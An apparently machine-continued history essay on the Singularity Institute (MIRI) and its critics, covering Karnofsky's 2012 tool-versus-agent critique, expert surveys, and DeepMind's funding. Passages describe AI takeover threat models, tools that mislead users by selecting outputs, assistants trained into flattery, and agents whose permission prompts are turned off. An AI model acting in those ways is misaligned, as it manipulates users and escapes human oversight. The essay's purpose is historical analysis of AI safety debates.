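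In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. It was spending about $500,000 a year and taking in somewhat more, $250,000 of it from Peter Thiel. Karnofsky told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity. But he had doubts about the team, because he thought people with rare insight into general intelligence should be able to produce something impressive along the way, such as a program for speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that publishing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could help cause the disaster they were trying to prevent. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't tell whether an organisation has dangerous insights or none at all.

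The staff mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the phone call and the emails that followed. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. (Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president, a conflict of interest that he discloses, according to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice.)

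Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky imagined a bomb that none of them understood and a bomb squad that might be on its way, and he saw little point in thinking up advice for the squad.

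### A Friendly goal in a powerful agent

Karnofsky (2012) posted a long essay about the Institute on LessWrong in May. GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision not to recommend the Institute, but he said the specific arguments were his alone. As he understood the Institute, it expected an AGI to have a utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is, and to reshape the world to maximise it. On this view, someone had to make that function "Friendly" before anyone switched the AGI on.

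His first objection was that even a machine with a supposedly Friendly function would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had built one, had an apparently airtight argument for its safety, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. The programmers might have stated their values wrongly, or stated them correctly without foreseeing the consequences. Or the function might be fine but the AI's model of the world flawed, and nobody would notice until the AI had already changed a great deal.

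Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. He borrowed a comparison from Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, who had pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that the Institute meant to place "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without a single experiment.

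Muehlhauser welcomed the point that Friendly AI was hard, which the Institute had been saying for years. He replied that even if work on Friendliness reduced the danger only a little, that was still a reduction, unless there was a safer way to build AI. The first objection therefore depended on the second, which proposed such a way. This is mostly right, but he overlooks the possibility that a theory with a hidden mistake could give a team the confidence to switch on a machine it would otherwise have left off.

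Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's 90 per cent figure. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, which limits the number of possible mistakes, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred experts would miss one. He also denied that he expected a proof to guarantee safety. The proof was meant to show that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, and most of the work lay in choosing the right goals. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. But the Institute believed that a wrong guess would be fatal, so his remark supports Karnofsky's point about experiments, even if nobody should take the exact percentage seriously.

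### Tool AI

Karnofsky's second objection drew the most discussion. He complained that the Institute assumed any AGI would be an agent, a program that acts in the world to achieve a goal, and had published practically nothing on the alternative, which he called a tool. According to Karnofsky, both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and lets the user decide what to do.

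Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can ask for another. He argued that such a program has no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anybody, though it may misunderstand a question. He distinguished this from the Institute's "Oracle AI", which he took to be an AI with dangerous goals that people keep confined and question. He thought that nearly all software ran as a tool or could easily do so, and that AGI probably would too. In his view, people could then use a tool AGI to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

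Yudkowsky replied that words like "calculate" and "display" hid the danger. Google Maps can't score every possible route, so it uses a search method that ignores most of them. For hard problems, finding a good method is most of the work. Anybody can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it took mathematicians and programmers about thirty years to show that twenty moves are always enough. A tool that planned a cure for cancer would have to do original research and write its own programs. Someone would have to make sure that this internal activity was safe, even if the tool's final output was just a report.

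The tool's report to its users is also a problem. Deep Blue can recommend a chess move, but the reason for the move is a search through billions of possible positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, chemists cannot tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. So the programmers might tell the tool to prefer plans that people can understand, and it would then have to predict how its users will react.

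A LessWrong reader gave an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. The example is contrived, but it shows that a program can cause harm just by selecting which true statement to output.

None of this shows that tools are as dangerous as agents, and Yudkowsky did not say they were. He said that deciding between them took specialists who could see what a mathematical design would do in practice, and that the Institute existed to employ such people. This argument serves the Institute's interests, but it may be correct. It also makes Karnofsky's charge of neglect less serious, because a specialist can study tools as well as agents. Yudkowsky added that tool AI had not seemed the obvious solution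 to Good, Minsky, Kurzweil, or Russell and Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook.

He also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers move data around in memory without asking their owners, and cars apply stability control without first suggesting it to a skidding driver. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without asking. He argued that Karnofsky had generalised from the programs people notice, which are the ones that interact with them. A system administrator who commented on the essay said that at work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act on the answer so that it would stop interrupting him.

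Tallinn had raised this problem a year earlier. In their emails, he and Karnofsky discussed a "master" program that repeatedly asks a question-answering AI for the best action and then carries it out. Tallinn imagined one that asked which messages to send over the Internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be easy to add, but he expected that people would not let a powerful AI act until they were very confident it was safe.

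Muehlhauser later answered that six careful teams might build tools and a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had already argued in the essay that anyone reckless enough to build an agent would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was better security. By this point the argument was less about software than about whether people would resist giving a useful program more freedom.

### Too many assumptions on both sides

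The third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many things happening together. Computers already surpassed people at a growing number of tasks, and Karnofsky thought specialised programs might transform the world, or at least the study of AI, long before anyone built an AGI. He had told Tallinn that the Institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet. He also thought safety might come as part of competence. The programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so making it more intelligent was much the same job as making it do what they wanted. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

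Muehlhauser replied with an argument that did not need a hard takeoff:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
2. The machines will not necessarily do what people want.
3. Research can make it more likely that they will.
4. That research may take a long time and few people are doing it, so it should start now.

This case is much more cautious than the one Karnofsky had criticised, and easier to believe. But it supports having a field of research, and gives no particular reason to think the Institute would be good at it. Muehlhauser widened the Institute's job in the same way, saying that its experts would study whatever approach to AI turned out to matter. That answers the charge that future developments would make their work irrelevant, but any group of clever people could give the same answer.

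Tallinn had raised the same objection about assumptions against Karnofsky. He wrote that the Institute's work would be as useless as Karnofsky supposed only if the first AGI were a tool, caused no side effects and never helped anyone build another kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but came close to his main intuitions. He still thought it most likely that specialised programs would overtake the Institute's work first.

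The essay also lists several familiar objections that Karnofsky did not rely on. AGI might be too far off to matter, or less powerful than the Institute supposed. It might negotiate with people rather than attack them, just as people have never managed to wipe out mosquitoes despite being far cleverer. He wrote that he would have found the Institute's case strong if these had been the only objections. He therefore accepted more of the thesis that intelligence brings power than one might expect from the Institute's most prominent critic.

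### The case against the organisation

The second half of the essay is about the Institute's competence. Karnofsky thought that claims as important as the Institute's should have won more impressive endorsements if they had been argued well. Supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had heard both speak at Singularity Summits and thought they disagreed with the Institute about safety. He saw no clear goals by which outsiders could judge its progress. The staff spent most of their time on blog posts and rationality training rather than on theory or AI. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year, and the Institute had never published an account of the theft that satisfied him.

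Karnofsky was particularly bothered that the staff and their supporters seemed to believe they were more rational than other people. He had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of posts on rationality and enjoyed them, but he did not think that writing well about rationality showed that the writer was unusually rational. He thought wealth, prizes or successful inventions would be better evidence. He also worried that people who believe they are more rational than others can blame every rejection of their arguments on the other side's poor reasoning instead of improving the arguments.

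Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky before publication that his complaints were either "correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or wrong in ways that the Institute had not explained clearly. In his full reply, he said that staff members, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He defended its public work by saying that a research team would need several million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the Institute first had to find people who cared enough to provide either. He rejected the idea of commercial products because he thought they would be a distraction.

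The Institute was already changing by then. Three or four people now checked its bank accounts regularly. It had adopted a strategic plan and begun to publish monthly progress reports, and it was setting up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to take over the training. Muehlhauser had no management experience and relied on books and on advice from people who had solved the same problems. When he phoned the Institute's official advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky said he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it, and that donations had kept it going until someone could.

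After changing its name, MIRI concentrated on mathematics. Open Philanthropy (2013), which grew out of GiveWell Labs, recorded a conversation that October in which Yudkowsky said that Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and organised research workshops. He said his own next job was to write up open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and the list of conversations in its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Amodei advised Karnofsky at a strategy meeting with MIRI in 2013.

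### A very small chance of saving the world

Many supporters told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unremarkable, because a tiny chance of saving everybody was worth more than the certainty of saving a few. He considered this a version of Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky had named. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. If that number is big enough, multiplying it by the tiny probability that the threat is real seems to show that one should pay.

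The philosopher Nick Beckstead had defended acting on small probabilities in the comments on GiveWell's post. He noted that in some American states a single vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody says those voters have been tricked. Preventing a 1 per cent risk of extinction would matter more than an election, he argued, so an effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of doing this might be worth funding, even though it would lower the risk by only one in a billion on average.

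Karnofsky agreed that a very small probability could still deserve attention. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one death on average, if he trusted the figures. But he could not honestly say that the Institute's chance of success was above any particular number. He avoided putting it lower only because he doubted that his brain could handle probabilities that small, which he didn't consider a reason to give money.

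The Institute accepted his conclusion. Its staff had told Karnofsky in the 2011 interview, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Muehlhauser repeated that the Institute did not consider the probability tiny. So it could not answer people who found its arguments weak by pointing to the size of the stakes. It had to show that the danger was likely enough to worry about and that its own work would help.

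In the essay, Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to save their money for a better organisation, because he thought withholding it would do more for the Institute's mission than giving it. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute was improving quickly and needed money to continue.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky (2016) announced a partial reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By early 2015 he had come to see value alignment, the problem of giving a powerful AI goals that fit human values, as a real risk.

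The biggest reason was that his view of the experts changed. In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that because they ignored the Institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that these resembled his own argument about tools. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have any concrete reason for dismissing it.

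The reception of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, further surprised Karnofsky. He thought it made much the same case as MIRI had, but more clearly, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or criticize it harshly. Instead, it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that Yudkowsky had cited, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky. He saw no AI researchers using his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it mattered much. Reports from an AI safety conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments.

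This was a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the thesis, but it is not evidence for the thesis, because people who have not thought about a danger cannot say how large it is. He also gave a technical reason, which bears more directly on the dispute. Two methods had become much more successful since 2012: deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He now thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that both methods made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. He did not rule out tools, but he thought they were more likely than before to prove impractical.

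His opinion of MIRI had also improved. He said it had become more focused, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the relevant MIRI staff. He also insisted less on feedback than before. Open Philanthropy had studied a hundred claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and many had followed the founders' original vision fairly closely, with less trial and error than he had expected.

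In 2012 Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the Institute's past competence but gave up none of its central thesis. Four years later Karnofsky accepted that AI might end up with the wrong goals and that the Institute had noticed this early. He could accept both points without believing in an intelligence explosion, since an AI with bad goals could be dangerous without ever improving itself. These points also do not make the Institute's old hope of building the first AGI itself any more realistic.

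Karnofsky's change of mind affected where money went. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was placing a bigger "bet" on this cause that year than on any other, though not necessarily in funding. Open Philanthropy later made grants to MIRI, which he had once advised donors not to support.

### Answering systems and agents in 2025 and 2026

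By 2025 the leading AI companies sold both kinds of product, often built on the same language model. A chat assistant that only answers questions is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. A coding agent edits files, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again until the task is done, and other agents operate a web browser for their users. Agents differ from chat assistants mainly in having an ordinary program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the commands it writes. This is the master program Tallinn described, and it is about as easy to write as he expected.

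Karnofsky was right that answering questions would come before acting, and that the two steps could be separated. Useful general systems first reached the public as programs that answered questions, and a developer can still decide whether one of them may act. This counts against the Institute, which had treated agency as part of what an AGI is. Yudkowsky had once written that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals to decide how to think. But language models learned a great deal about the world by predicting the next word of a text, and nobody had to give them a plan for the future first.

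But Karnofsky had also expected people to keep such systems as tools until they were very confident of their safety. Companies sold agents without waiting for that, while warning customers to check the work. Their reasons were much the same as those Yudkowsky and the system administrator had given. Asking a person at every step is slow, and customers will pay to avoid it.

Language models also lack the transparency that made tools attractive. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had imagined that programmers would work out how people make predictions and write the method as code. Engineers instead train language models, and cannot read the result as a list of options with scores. A model can generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. Companies also train chat assistants partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being agreed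 with, so training can make even a system that only talks flatter its users. This is a mild case of the trouble Yudkowsky predicted for any tool whose makers reward it for satisfying the person who reads its report.

Many coding agents still show each command to the user and wait for permission before running it, as Karnofsky proposed. They usually have a setting that turns off these permission requests.

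## How transhumanists, AI researchers and cultural critics regarded the Institute

In 2012 Karnofsky supposed that AI experts had good arguments against the Institute but had not bothered to publish them. Three years earlier, a panel of leading AI researchers had published its opinion of the intelligence explosion but left out the arguments. Other researchers had emailed their opinions to XiXiDu. People outside the field often judged the Institute's ideas by how much they sounded like religion.

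### The comparison with religion

People were comparing the Singularity to earlier hopes of transcendence before the Institute existed, and some of the first to do so were sympathetic. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, the novelist David Brin placed Vinge's Singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill rather than prayer. His earlier examples were Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, and the enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s. He noticed that people with such hopes often feel contempt for ordinary society, which is often unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

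Brin then said that he himself thought a singularity was very likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He was treating a reason to hope for a singularity as a reason to expect one, much like the habit he had just described.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, worried about how religious overtones affected people's thinking. The Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted him in the same collection. Sandberg thought the most dangerous version of the Singularity was the one where people become something wholly different and unknowable. Once somebody says that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, people stop asking questions, as some believers do when they reach the will of God. They may also feel helpless, because they see the event as destiny.

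This warning applies quite well to the Singularitarian list of 1999, whose charter barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle. It applies poorly to the later Institute, because Yudkowsky rejected the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable, and the work on Friendly AI made sense only if people could still affect the outcome.

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric and wrote a blog about technology and democracy, was much less friendly. In *A Superlative Schema*, Carrico (2007) argued that transhumanists had turned the attributes of God into engineering goals. Omniscience had become superintelligence, omnipotence had become enhanced bodies and very long lives, and perfect goodness had become material abundance for all. Theologians have never comfortably reconciled God's attributes, and he thought the technical versions were just as incoherent. In his view,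 talk of superintelligence has no real content beyond ordinary science and other well-founded belief, which many people produce and check together. He attributed these goals to a fear of human limits and called the organised believers a "Robot Cult".

An anonymous commenter warned Carrico against using that label for everyone who thinks strong AI is possible, likely within the century and very important. The commenter also argued that present choices depend on forecasts. If today's five-year-olds might live a thousand years and today's fifty-year-olds will not, that affects whose deaths a health programme should try hardest to prevent. Carrico replied that he did not object to foresight, but wanted people to consider many scenarios and start from present problems rather than work towards one ideal end fixed in advance.

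The weak point in his scheme is the step from omniscience to superintelligence. Good's machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, which doesn't require it to know everything. People can understand this idea without theology.

Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil: a world that has gone wrong, a perfect world about to replace it, and new bodies for its inhabitants. The Institute did not expect such a happy ending by default, but its teachings could understandably make a newcomer think of a sect. It taught that ordinary history might soon end, that the result would be either wonderful or terrible for everyone, and that a few people who understood this could make the difference if others gave them money.

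In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan compares Yudkowsky's beliefs with those of the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He argued that whether a self-improving AI would improve rapidly or stall depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapists either way, so finding escapists among the believers is very weak evidence about the algorithms. He said that to find out whether there are goblins in your closet, you should look in the closet, however childish it is to believe in goblins.

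This is a good defense of the thesis, because a claim can begin as a wish, or look like a religious one, and still be true. But nobody could yet test the thesis, and most of the people whom the Institute asked for money could not follow the technical arguments about it. They had to decide how far to trust the people making the claim, and motives matter for that. Yudkowsky's own posts about his teenage faith in intelligence are about as strong evidence of motive as a critic could ask for. AI researchers had a motive to reject the thesis, since they would not have wanted to learn that their work might kill everyone.

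### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI wanted the panel to review, among other things, the possibility that computers would reach or surpass human intelligence in various ways. Its members included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Margaret Boden, none of whom worked for the Institute. After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

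Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They divided popular views of the future into utopian ones, which they associated with Kurzweil, and catastrophic ones, which they blamed on novels and films about robots. They did not mention the Institute, whose view fit neither category because it expected the outcome to depend on the goals AI's builders chose.

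Horvitz and Selman gave hardly any reasons for the scepticism. The closest they came was to note that biologists had gone to Asilomar in 1975 because a sudden advance alarmed them, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers often found the pace disappointing. This is a fair reason not to expect human-level AI soon, but it has little bearing on what would happen once machines did the research, as Finney had pointed out to Hanson in 1998. LessWrong's members noticed the report late, and one complained that he could find nothing from the panel to justify its position.

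The panel suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But some panelists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish different kinds and learn how likely each one was. The panel was therefore proposing to reassure people about something that some of its own members thought needed a better definition. It also recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected results. The Institute could have agreed with that, though it had much more powerful systems in mind.

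Most of the panel's advice was about nearer-term problems. It wanted AI that protects privacy, explains its reasoning and works well with people. It asked who would be liable when a partly autonomous system gives bad medical advice, and how people would react to machines that only appear to care about them. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims and reasons about how to harm them.

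The press found the radical outcomes more interesting. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) carried a photograph of a robot plugging itself in, captioned "Servant now, master later?" Horvitz told the paper that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture. He had felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some statement because the technologists and the worriers had become so loud. Mitchell, a panelist, left the meeting more worried. He said it had changed his thinking and made him want to speak out, in particular about how much data companies collect on people, which was a separate concern from the radical outcomes.

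Some AI researchers took the Singularity more seriously in private moments. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) imagined his laboratory building a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and everyone leaving to celebrate without switching it off. If the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person, by noon on Monday it will have spent the equivalent of more than 8,200 years alone. Kuipers wrote that he did not worry much, because the AI would most likely have gone mad from boredom, but that on some days the possibility scared "the daylights" out of him.

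### What AI researchers told XiXiDu

XiXiDu (Alexander Kruel) had asked in 2010 why informed people were not warning everyone if the Institute was right. In 2011 he began writing to many AI researchers to ask when they expected human-level AI, whether it might quickly make itself far superhuman, and how likely it was to cause human extinction if badly made. He defined a badly made AI as one that can modify itself and is not provably safe, so he was asking them about Goertzel's Scary Idea.

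AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, twenty of whom gave full answers about dates. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50 per cent by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2070. Most interviewees found extinction implausible. The sample did not fairly represent the field. Of the 27 people whose predictions were detailed enough for the Institute's own dataset, AI Impacts classes ten as AGI researchers, who presumably chose that work because they thought it could succeed. Many other people wrote back to decline an interview.

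The individual answers are more informative than the medians.

| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI | Massively superhuman less than five years later | Extinction through badly made AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | rejected the question | zero | zero |
| Tim Finin | in 100 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2052 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Nils Nilsson | 2050, for 80% of human jobs | 90% | 0.01% this century |
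| Shane Legg | 2028 | could be very fast or impossible | perhaps 5%, perhaps 50%, within about a year |

Hayes called the idea of extinction "ludicrous". He argued that nobody had demonstrated self-modification in any useful sense, since a learning program, like a person, becomes better informed without becoming more intelligent. He also objected to the idea of a "human level", because machines were already far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Peter Bentley of University College London thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world.

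Nilsson, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, gave the most surprising answers. He saw an even chance that a machine able to do most human jobs would become massively superhuman within days, yet he put the risk of extinction from AI this century at one in ten thousand, well below Finin's figure. He therefore accepted something very like a hard takeoff but rejected the danger that the Institute thought would follow. He may have pictured machines that keep doing the jobs people give them. Another interviewee, Michael Dyer, was by contrast certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their robot masters decided to keep some of them.

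If Karnofsky's hidden counterarguments existed, these interviews were a good place to find them. Several researchers gave reasons, and one, who stayed anonymous, made much the same point as Max More, that researchers with human-level intelligence had not got far with the problem either. But a good number answered a different question from the one XiXiDu meant. Hayes, for example, saw no reason why a machine should have any emotional attitude towards people, friendly or unfriendly. The Institute feared a machine that had no such attitude but did have a goal that people were in the way of.

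LessWrong's readers criticized the researchers' answers to XiXiDu's survey at length, sometimes rudely. One called Hayes "the most clueless of the bunch", and another recalled that in 1930 nearly all the top physicists had dismissed the atomic bomb. One researcher looked at the comments and wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Some readers feared that the survey would make AI researchers less willing to listen, and they suggested better questions for the next round. They were right to criticize XiXiDu's use of "human level", a term that confused nearly everyone.

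The Institute had admirers in the field. Karnofsky and Tallinn include Tallinn's account of a conference in Oxford where Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer, said that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The account is second-hand, and Looks already had ties to these circles through his work on Goertzel's OpenCog. Still, he spoke up for Yudkowsky when most people in his position dismissed the subject or kept quiet about it.

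### The thesis in academic print

The Institute published most of its early papers on its own website, and Yudkowsky had no degree. The Institute invited David Chalmers, a philosopher already famous for his work on consciousness, to speak at its 2009 Summit in New York. He then wrote "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the first thorough treatment of the intelligence explosion in an academic philosophy journal. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it and later devoted a special issue to replies.

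Chalmers set out Good's argument in steps: there will be human-level AI before long, AI more intelligent than any person soon afterwards, and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He added that something might prevent each step, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. He allowed "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Philosophers who read him therefore read about a much slower explosion than the one Yudkowsky had forecast on the Extropian list.

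In 2012 the academic publisher Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose four editors belonged to neither side. It included Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper and a defence of the intelligence explosion by Richard Loosemore and Goertzel. Sceptics also had a good deal of space, including a chapter in which Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues called belief in the Singularity a matter of faith. The editors reprinted the AAAI panel's findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). The Institute's warnings were still largely unheeded at the time, but according to a cheerful commentary printed with the reprint, "No one need cry in the wilderness for help on this", because more and more people would join the work, mostly for happy reasons.

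Inclusion in an academic book shows that scholars thought the thesis worth debating, but not that they believed it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad divides earlier replies into those that doubt general intelligence exists and those that doubt machines will reach the human level soon. He grants both disputed claims for the sake of argument and attacks the assumptions about growth instead. He treats Chalmers and Bostrom as the leading philosophical defenders and mentions the Institute mainly as a place where people studied the idea. He also writes that the hypothesis "drew the panel's ire". This overstates the panel's hostility, since its report recommended further research on the hypothesis.

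### Donors, Summits and DeepMind

Donors took the Institute more seriously than professors did. Some of them, including Thiel and Tallinn, were used to backing ideas that sounded mad. Tallinn told Karnofsky that he did not know the Institute's research output well. He thought its main contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, because no one else had told him about it and many AI developers he met weren't aware of it. As a programmer, he could also vouch that its staff were very intelligent. When Karnofsky asked whether raising awareness or building safety tools mattered more, Tallinn chose the tools, though the Institute had so far mostly raised awareness.

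The Institute raised most of that awareness through its annual Singularity Summit. The first, held at Stanford in 2006, featured Kurzweil and Thiel but also the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had serious doubts about Kurzweil's forecasts. Respectable speakers made the subject look more respectable, and the Institute got to choose them. But the summits also made the Institute hard to tell apart from Kurzweil. Horgan admits that his first interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

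The Summit of August 2010 had the largest consequences. Its speakers included Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting an AI company in London called DeepMind. The Institute's Canadian branch had already awarded Legg a $10,000 prize for his research. According to the journalist Cade Metz in *Genius Makers* (2021), Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to Thiel about chess instead of asking for money on the spot. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn also invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

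Legg told XiXiDu the following year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He had listened to the Institute and agreed with it about the danger, but had also founded a company to build AI. He thought people knew too little about the risk, but feared that if large companies and governments became alarmed, they might start an arms race. He also said that nobody could do much to make AI safe in advance, because they did not yet understand how it would work.

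This was a strange success for an organisation that wanted others to slow down. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing him and surely exaggerated. But the 2010 meeting is good evidence that the Institute's ideas and contacts mattered to people with money and technical skill well before academics paid it much attention.

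### Who got the credit after 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than anything the Institute published to make the danger a respectable subject. Bostrom's own view had changed since 1998, when his comment for Hanson described a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into park benches. He found such a mind plausible, but thought it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. He believed a superintelligence would end up with the wrong values only if somebody made a serious mistake. A large part of the 2014 book explains how easy that mistake is to make, which Yudkowsky had been saying since the early 2000s. Bostrom cited him, but Bostrom was an Oxford professor published by a university press, and most reviewers treated the argument as Bostrom's.

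AI researchers were changing their minds at about the same time, for their own reasons. In the slides for a talk called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, recalled that its members had felt no great urgency because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist". Five years later, he wrote, the mood had shifted among a good fraction of researchers, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. He credited this advance to neural networks with much more computing power and data, and admitted that the field had not predicted it. He did not mention any of the Institute's arguments, though he listed "Friendly AI by design" among the promising directions, with the name of Stuart Russell, the textbook author, beside it.

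Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise traced the field's new interest in its own future to the field itself, giving the AAAI panel as the origin of the much longer study he was starting. This account is accurate, but it leaves out the Institute.

Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, complained that the media were relentlessly covering the fears of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, none of whom did AI research. She recommended a survey of distinguished AI researchers' views by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become known on LessWrong. According to Coefficient Giving, Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a younger organisation, to distribute to researchers working on AI risk.

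By the mid-2010s, the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous had gained considerable credibility. The idea of an intelligence explosion had gained somewhat less, and the Institute had gained very little outside its own circle.

The Institute's people reached a large audience in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, and they called for an international halt. The book became a bestseller and the economist Ben Bernanke, among others, praised it, but reviews were sharply divided. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker treated Yudkowsky and Soares as lending credibility to the fantasies of technology billionaires, a criticism that partly resembles what Carrico had said in 2007.

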